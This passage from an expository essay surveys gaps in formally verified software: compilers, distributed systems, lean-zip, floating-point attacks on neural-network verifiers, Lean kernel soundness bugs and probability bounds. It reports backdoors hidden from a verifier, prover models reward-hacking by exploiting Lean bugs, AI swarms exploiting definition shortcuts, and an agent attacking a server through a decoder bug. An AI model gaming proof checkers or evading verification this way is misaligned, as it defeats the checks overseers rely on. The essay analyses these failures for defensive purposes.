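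CompCert also had bugs, but those that silently produced wrong code were in parts its developers had not proved. Csmith found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimizes programs, after about six years of processor time, although it had found such errors in the middle end of every other compiler. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, quotes this result. Forty years earlier, Lipton, De Millo and Perlis had predicted that verifiers would always reject real programs.

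Another CompCert bug came from the formal description of PowerPC processors, which left out a 16-bit limit on numbers in instructions. As a result, the compiler sometimes generated instructions containing a number too large to fit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected them, so users got an error message rather than a wrong result.

The tests also had gaps, because Csmith did not then generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Six years of clean tests are therefore little evidence that CompCert compiles those features correctly, whereas the proof covers whichever of them fall within CompCert's formal definition of C.

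### Three distributed systems and a compression library

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps data consistent across several servers. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the verification.

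Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed that no message arrives twice, but its shim sent messages by a method that can duplicate them. Other bugs were in the specifications. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that a specification can guarantee too little, for example by leaving open whether a server may carry out the same request twice. If the request is a payment, the customer could be charged twice. The remaining bugs were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the program searching for a proof had crashed.

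None of the 16 was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Faria (2017) pointed this out in a mailing-list discussion of the study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, and quoted the researchers' statement that they had spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in particular. They had also examined known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found a sharp contrast. Jones (2017) objected in the same discussion that the comparison should be with systems checked by other means. He asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money, a question that neither this study nor the one on compilers answers.

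A case from April 2026 has the same pattern, although AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. Ten agents, working without human help, built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of their main theorems is that for any data under 1 gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, Anthropic's language model, would not give up if it learned that the code was verified, and then had Claude attack the remaining code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by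 hand. It found two faults, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

A 156-byte ZIP file crashed the program. Its header gave a false, enormous size for the compressed data inside. No theorems had been proved about the module that reads such headers, and it passed the size on without comparing it with the size of the file, a check that the ordinary unzip program makes. The program then tried to reserve more memory than the computer had.

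The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if the size given in the file's header is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23. The program then reads the file into that space and overwrites the memory beyond it, an error of the kind attackers use to take over a computer. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.

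A proof that the header module never requests more bytes than the file contains would have prevented the crash and kept this file from triggering the runtime bug. The theorem about compression did not help because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and attackers write their own files. Lean's language rules exclude many memory errors from any program, proved or not, so the lack of such errors here is not entirely due to the theorem.

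### Why faults gather at the edges

These faults lay outside the proofs partly as a matter of logic, since a property with a valid proof can fail only where an assumption does. The bug hunts also show, as logic alone could not, that the formal models of C, Lean and the protocols were accurate enough for the proved parts to survive years of determined testing. They show too that the remaining faults are concentrated in a small part of the trusted base, mostly where verified code meets unverified code, so testers can focus there. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that does this, and it automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

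A buyer cannot tell from the label "formally verified" what the verification covered. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but says that hearing someone has verified a system does not fill him with confidence, because people mean so many different things by "verified."

Attackers can also look for flaws at the edges of what was proved, and AI makes this easier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in the compiler for Rust, a language people choose for its safety, and in the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before Linux runs them inside its kernel. Many other programs depend on both working correctly.

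The same researchers measured how much it helps to know what a program is supposed to do. They gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of software with 21 known bugs. When the model had only the source code, it rediscovered 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also stated the rule that each bug broke, it found 20 and 21. A precise specification is therefore valuable even to people who never finish a formal proof. (The newer models appeared to remember some of the older bugs from their training, so these figures may overstate how well they would do on new ones.)

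### Proofs that ignore rounding

A proof about a neural network may also fail to cover the program's arithmetic. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact sum needs 25 binary digits.

Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input *x* and then subtracts it again. Over the real numbers the output is *x*, so a verifier can prove that when *x* is between 0.5 and 1, the output is at least 0.5. On the computer, rounding in the first step removes *x*, so the output is 0 for all of those inputs. If the computer did the subtraction before adding *x*, the output would be right. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different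 results on different machines.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate proofs about ordinary trained networks. They adjusted the brightness of images until an exact verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the label. They then searched those changes and found some that did alter the label because of rounding error.

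Rounding errors pose little danger when the network was built in good faith. They are usually tiny compared with the difference between a network's scores for two labels, so an engineer can require a proof that the right label's score is higher than any other by more than the largest possible error. This protection fails if an attacker supplies the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks with very large and very small weights, so that rounding inside the verifier hid part of what the network did. They used this to add a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular pattern in the input switches on, and the verifier did not detect it. They also found that small random changes to the weights defeat their attack, though they expected other attacks to work.

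Some verifiers now round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that their computed ranges always contain the exact result over the real numbers. This accounts for rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently when deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A verifier could instead model the exact sequence of operations on one machine, but this takes much more computation, and the proof would no longer apply if the graphics processor or software library changed. Developers can also run a network on whole numbers, which computers add exactly as long as the sums stay in range.

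### Compiled code from 123 libraries

Until recently, verifying software down to machine code was rarely practical. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that experts need years to verify software by hand, and that start-ups hope to reduce this to hours or days. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a large test of this idea. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

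The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Its volunteers and library developers write small test programs, or entry points, that pass whatever bytes they receive to a library. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each theorem is the claim that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof checker verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

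People wrote these tests before anyone attempted a proof, so the theorems are less open to De Millo and colleagues' objection about specifications rewritten to fit the program. Someone still has to check that each theorem expresses the test it came from.

The proofs assume a machine with a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, which has an open and comparatively simple instruction set. Each program runs as a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time, and contains all the library code it needs. The proofs use a formal model in place of Linux itself.

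RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that attempts at proof also revealed hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. In one, a counter could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML data, and a third let a program get around a restriction on loading files. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers could have missed it indefinitely, because they mostly try small inputs, which run faster. Claude patched bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

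The project took a few weeks. Keles puts its output at a billion lines of Rocq, or more than 4 million per entry point. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the cost considerably.

The property is modest, since an image decoder that turned every file into a black square would satisfy it, and so would a login library that accepted every password. The theorems do not cover functions that the entry points do not reach, or errors that occur only when several threads run at once. EconoTimes notes that they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude found proofs for the 239 entry points but could not find them for some others.

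Most servers and phones have x86 or ARM processors, which run different machine code from the code in the theorems. The patches, however, correct the source code and so remove the errors on every processor, which may make the bugs the project's most useful result for now. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first step toward proofs for ordinary computers. The security companies Zellic and V12 have published a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Leip argues that proofs about binaries need a much smaller trusted base than proofs about source code, partly because they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

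Anthropic is reporting on its own model and publishing only some of the material, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove and previously unreleased parts of the trusted base. It has invited others to verify the work. They can easily check the proofs with Rocq, but they will have to read the specifications and the model of the machine themselves.

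### Software around a language model

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The program multiplies and adds these numbers to produce text. Engineers might prove that the program never crashes and does the arithmetic correctly, whatever weights it loads. But that proof would hold for a malicious model as well as a helpful one. To learn anything about how a model will behave, people have to study its particular weights, and nobody knows how to do that with proofs for large language models.

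Some proofs can establish which model is running without showing that it behaves safely. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. A customer could tell if a company had switched to a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one the public uses. If the evaluator found that the model gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of cases, FlashProve could confirm that customers are getting the same model, but it would not lower that rate.

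FlashProve is another example of refinement that is still incomplete. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that its developers do not promise that the three agree. They wrote two programs to check FlashProve's proofs. One, in Lean, is slow but comes with a proof that it accepts only what the main theorem covers. The other, in C++, is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which suggests but does not guarantee that they always will. The program that generates the proofs is not formally verified, but this matters less because a bug in it cannot make a correct checker accept a false claim. A bug could still prevent it from proving a true claim or cause it to leak private information.

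On a model with 400 billion parameters, generating a reply with a proof took about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as generating one without, but anyone could check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds.

Proofs about ordinary software can still limit the harm a model does, since a model acts through other programs. An agent that wants to take over a server might send it an image file designed to exploit a bug in the decoder. If the decoder has a proof like those for the 123 libraries, and the proof covers the processor the server uses, no such file will corrupt the decoder's memory, however capable the agent is. But an agent with permission to send email can still defraud someone with a message that every program along the way handles correctly.

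## The proof checker

People rely on Claude's proofs about open-source libraries because Rocq's kernel accepted them. If that kernel had a fault, one of the theorems could be false, and nobody would discover this by reading. Kang and Kim listed the verifier as one of four places where risk remains after a proof. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of faults in the kernel of Lean, the most popular proof assistant in current AI work.

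### How a kernel decides

Most of a proof assistant helps people and AI systems find proofs. Lean has tactics, programs that fill in routine steps, and an elaborator, which translates what a person types into a bare formal language. The kernel reads the finished proof in that language and accepts or rejects it. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that nobody has to trust the tactics, however complicated, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

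In Lean, a proposition is a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose engineers have proved "if the brakes engage within 0.2 seconds, the robot stops in time", and someone applies this function to a proof that the brakes engage within 0.3 seconds. The kernel compares the type the function accepts with the type it received, finds that they differ, and rejects the proof. Comparing types is harder than comparing text, because the kernel has to calculate to determine that expressions such as 2 + 2 and 4 count as the same thing.

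### What one bug allows

A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaborative effort in Lean, describes such bugs as rare but not unknown.

If the kernel accepts a single contradiction, it can be used to prove anything. Suppose it accepts both "the robot stops" and "the robot does not stop". From the first, it follows that the robot stops or the agent never overspends. The second rules out the robot stopping, so it follows that the agent never overspends. The same steps would prove any other statement, true or false. Logicians write a contradiction as False, so people who look for soundness bugs try to get the kernel to accept a proof of False.

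In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who co-wrote the 1979 paper on social processes, warn that one false lemma in a shared library could invalidate everything that later proofs build on it. The damage from an honest mistake is usually smaller. A proof is invalid only if it depends on the fault, and a team can recheck its stored proofs with the repaired kernel, which rejects any that depend on it.

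But someone can exploit the fault to deceive, so Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. One or more kernels then check this data outside the sandbox, and comparator confirms that the proved theorem is the one in the trusted file.

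### The bugs of 2026

Lean's designers made its kernel small partly because Rocq, then called Coq, had soundness bugs from time to time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version.

The table below uses the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (2026). It includes two independent checkers: nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean.

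| Fault | Found by | What an attacker needed | Independent checks | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some definitions could contain undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A program running in the same process as the kernel | Comparator not affected | 22 July |
| Unused parameters of some data types escaped checking | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | A program that hands a declaration straight to the kernel | nanoda did not have the fault; lean4lean did | 28 July |
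| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Specially built input | nanoda rejected both known exploits | 21 August |
| The kernel could fail to recognize a proposition | Selsam, as above | Specially built input | nanoda had the fault; lean4lean probably did not | 21 August |
| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam, as above | Specially built input and at least 18 GB of free memory | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime not affected | 21 August |

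Hulin's bug was of little use to attackers, because a malicious program in the kernel's own process already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Kumar's bug was more serious and became famous. On 25 July he published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

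skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped unused parameters without checking them, so a malformed expression could hide there. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, so the proof bypassed the front end. Nanoda did check those parameters, but the old version had an unrelated bug that let the hidden expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

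They then searched the kernel for more soundness faults. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list three more, one of which could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

Selsam's three reports followed. In the first, the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes fails to recognize that they are. This is safe on its own, because it can only make the kernel reject a valid proof. But the kernel also combined earlier results. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal, even when the direct test would have failed. An attacker could order the comparisons so that two parts of the kernel gave conflicting results, and derive False from the conflict.

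The second fault concerned Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Because of this rule, the kernel has to block the extraction of data from a proof. Otherwise someone could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, and conclude that 0 = 1. In some unclear cases, the kernel skipped this safeguard because it classified an expression as not being a proposition when it should have rejected the expression.

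According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), only deliberately constructed input triggers the summer's three bugs, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources and not to a team that compiles only its own code. They changed almost nothing for the warehouse engineers, who write their own proofs, but they matter a great deal when a gatekeeper accepts proofs from the agent it is meant to restrain, as in the payment contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues.

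### When a second kernel helps

Running a second kernel is the obvious defense, and people often assume that it multiplies their confidence. Let A be the event that the first kernel has an exploitable fault, and B that the second one does. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If each kernel has a 20 percent chance of such a fault and the faults are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If a fault in the first raises the chance of one in the second to, say, 60 percent, the chance that both have one is 12 percent. If the second kernel is a copy of the first, the chance is still 20 percent, so running the copy doesn't reduce the risk.

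Lean kernels can share bugs because developers copy code. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had ported that part of the official kernel. Kernels can also share bugs because nobody has fully written down the rules that a Lean kernel should enforce. In the September 2026 wager post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a Lean programmer complains that whatever the kernel accepts implicitly defines Lean's theory. People who write a new kernel then have to learn the rules from the old one, and may reproduce its mistakes.

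According to the postmortem, the two bugs involved in the false disproof were unrelated, which contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's claim that nanoda missed it because of "shared architectural blind spots". Their claim does fit the fault in recognizing propositions, which nanoda also had. Lean4lean's developers had probably avoided that fault, so a user who required current versions of all three kernels to agree would probably have rejected every false proof in the table that could get past comparator.

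A second kernel protects less against an attacker than against accidental errors, even if its bugs are unrelated to those in the first. An accidental error would be very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs in the same proof, but Kumar's proof did, because the expression hidden through Lean's bug was chosen to exploit nanoda's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. An old bug in a second kernel is public knowledge, so users have to keep both kernels up to date. They also have to turn the second one on, and the example configuration in comparator's documentation on Lean's package site leaves nanoda off.

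### Faults outside the kernel

Lean can also skip the kernel for part of a proof. A calculation that would take the kernel hours may take seconds as compiled code, and Lean lets users accept the compiled answer as an assumption. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case where this failed. With help from GPT-5.6, the company found that a function for cutting pieces out of a string was defined to return an empty string in one extreme case, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string was not empty, and use that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed the blue marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

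The kernel was not at fault, and listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed an extra one. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions within five days. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow that was also a runtime fault, but it endangered running programs and did not produce a proof of anything false. Selsam's counter bug is both a runtime fault and a threat to proof checking, because the official kernel runs on the Lean runtime and memory corruption there can change the kernel's result.

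### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of a statement nobody wanted. Suppose a company asks for a proof that an agent never exceeds its budget of 2,000 euros, and an engineer writes the theorem as

2000 − *spent* ≥ 0

where *spent* is a natural number, that is, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2000 − 2700 is 0. The theorem is true whatever the agent spends, and every kernel will accept it. If the engineer writes *spent* ≤ 2000 instead, the theorem means what the company wanted.

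Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for errors of this kind in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these collections, with about 10,000 problems. Lean could confirm the defect in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's conditions contradict each other. Many of the other warnings may be harmless, and the versions overlap, so these figures do not give an error rate. One problem defined the shortest repeating pattern in a way that no pattern could satisfy, so a prover could solve it in one line without doing any of the mathematics.

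AI systems also find such openings in their own work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one research swarm, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes automatic checks that researchers set up to catch such problems in a large AI-written proof. One check looks for theorems that assume something close to their own conclusion, and another looks for steps that the AI left unproved. These checks catch only known tricks, so a person still has to read the theorem statement and its definitions. That is much less work than reading the proof, which is usually far longer.

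### Attack as a test and as a temptation

De Moura's postmortem treats the Collatz affair as evidence that the system works. An attacker needed two distinct bugs to fool two kernels, and developers fixed both quickly. The organization that develops Lean has promised more testing and more independent kernels. On this reading, a checker that strong AI models have attacked for months, with every success made public, deserves more trust than one that nobody has tried to break. Lean 3's record may be clean partly because nobody had such tools to attack it.

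DeMillo and Lipton see a regress, because trusting the kernel requires trusting the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. They are right that the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" is too strong. But they also include the language model's reasoning among the things people must trust, and a kernel makes that unnecessary. Mario Carneiro and others have been trying to reduce what else people must trust by proving lean4lean correct, but they had not yet formalized its treatment of nested data types, the area where the Collatz bug was.

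More worryingly, AI companies may be unintentionally training models to break proof checkers. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for each proof that Lean accepts, so a false proof that passes gets the same reward as a true one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained this way, that depended on a bug in Lean's front end. The bug made a search command report success even though the kernel had never approved a finished theorem. Three proofs are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a model can benefit from a bug before its developers know the bug exists. The wager post adds that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff found all the bugs they reported by looking for them or noticed some when a model cheated during training.

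Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently important result that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. He expects models trained on Lean to learn to cheat in ways that people overlook. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks the cheating will be easy to spot. Exploits usually need unusual commands that a text search can find, and they tend to fail when someone examines the proof in a second way. For instance, Lean reports an error at once if you write out the malformed declaration from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code. Thomas is less confident about large proofs, since a model can produce 100 million lines with a small trick hidden anywhere in them.

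Thomas's argument works well for a famous conjecture, because experts will examine a surprising result. It is weaker for a routine certificate that an agent submits to a payment system. No expert will examine that certificate, so the defense has to be automatic. The gatekeeper can fix the theorem in advance, accept only exported proofs, and refuse any on which up-to-date kernels disagree. Developers can apply the same rule in training by rewarding a proof only if every kernel accepts it. They can also have someone review the disagreements, since each one means that at least one checker has a fault or a limit.

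## Probability bounds and what they are worth

Even if every Lean kernel accepts a proof that an AI system has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster this year, the actual chance may be much higher. The people deciding whether to switch the system on need to know the actual chance.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain the difference with a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument behind the figure is sound. Then

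P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. The proof supplies only P(X | A), which here is at most 10⁻⁹. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it is. The second term is then 10⁻² × 10⁻³, so P(X) is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the proved figure. Strengthening the proof to 10⁻¹² would hardly change this, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve the risk.

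A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also describe a calculation that put the chance of a particle collider at Brookhaven producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3 percent. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the safety case. It had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The corrected calculation still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

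Ord and colleagues consider an argument sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculation is correct. A machine-checked proof makes calculation errors very unlikely, but does much less to prevent errors in the model. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

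One objection is that nobody knows P(not A) or P(X | not A), so the result is guesswork. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to extract rough probabilities from experts' judgments, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. Rough numbers are also enough to show which term dominates. Another objection is that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

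A second, independent argument reduces the problem. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth. They should evaporate. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Three good arguments are much better than one, but they cannot justify that much confidence.

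### How much testing a small probability needs

Tests use the real system, so they can reveal flaws in a model, but supporting a claim that failure is rare takes a great many of them. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest plausible *p* after *n* successes is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 3/*n*. A bound of 10⁻⁶ takes three million trials, which is 82 years of testing if the warehouse robot meets 100 people a day.

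In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to observe a failure in an aircraft system that has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. Someone who already trusts the program can expect more, but most of their confidence then comes from that prior trust rather than from the test. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years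 of running. Testers would almost never find such a fault, but if 5,000 customers ran the program continuously, one of them would encounter it about once a year.

If a test reveals a fault, repairing it may introduce another, so the count of successful trials has to start again. The same applies each time a neural network is retrained.

### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how combining tests with a proof can support a lower failure probability than the tests alone. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complicated, so engineers assume it has faults and test it to find out how often it fails when needed. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail dangerously however long it runs.

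As with Lean kernels, engineers cannot assume that two ordinary programs fail independently, because a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Experiments with separately written programs have confirmed this. Perfection is different because it does not vary from one situation to the next. If we know the probability that B is imperfect, a failure of A today tells us nothing more about it. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

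P(system fails when needed) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

where *p*A is the probability that A fails and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect. This bound is cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The result fits the formula of Ord and colleagues. The chance that the argument for B is flawed is *p*B, and the chance of harm if it is flawed is at most *p*A. Usually people have to guess the second probability, but here they can measure it by testing A.

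The multiplication has conditions. The channels must share as little as possible, and B must be free of dangerous failures, not just proved to meet a specification that might be wrong. The assessors must also have no common reason to doubt both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared faults and linked doubts by adding a term *C*:

P(system fails when needed) ≤ *C* + *p*A × *p*B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*A and 10⁻² for *p*B, so *C* + *p*A × *p*B is 2 × 10⁻⁵. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 150,000 failure-free trials to support that total directly, but only 3,000 to support the figure for A. The proof and other evidence about B have to justify only 99 percent confidence that B is perfect. If *p*A and *p*B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵ because *C* alone is 10⁻⁵.

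The warehouse robot has this structure if its learned planner also tries to avoid people, with the planner as channel A and the braking program as channel B. But both use the same brakes on the same floor, so a leaking pallet can make both fail at once. If the floor is wet one morning in a hundred, 10⁻⁵ is much too low for *C*.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a failure of this kind on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Both had faults, but the system still classed one as healthy, so the warning computer ignored the alarm. The designers may have added this rule to avoid false alarms, which are a risk with any backup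 that can intervene on its own.

The condition about the assessors' beliefs is the hardest to check. An assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) revisit this dependence, which earlier work had left unresolved.

### Privacy as a number

Differential privacy is a widely used formal guarantee expressed as a number. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and publishes the model. Someone who studies it might work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, which could reveal that the patient had a certain disease. To prevent this, developers add random noise during training.

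Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance, such as 10⁻⁵. Apart from that allowance, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Small differences in ε therefore matter a great deal, as these figures for δ = 0 show:

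| | ε = 0.21 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| e^ε | 1.23 | 2,981 |
| An attacker thought there was a 50 percent chance that a patient was in the data. How sure can the model make them? | 55 percent | 99.97 percent |
| The same, starting from 1 percent | 1.2 percent | 97 percent |
| An attack wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 outsiders. What share of the real patients can it identify? | 0.12 percent | 99.97 percent |

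At ε = 0.21, even the best possible attack reveals almost nothing. A guarantee of ε = 8 is also a theorem, but it allows the best attack to make the attacker nearly certain. Real attacks on a model with ε = 8 may reveal much less, but then the evidence that patients are safe comes from the failed attacks, not from the theorem. No value of ε above zero justifies a vendor's claim that re-identifying anyone is impossible, an example NIST gives in announcing its guidelines on such claims.

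### An audit with 200,000 models

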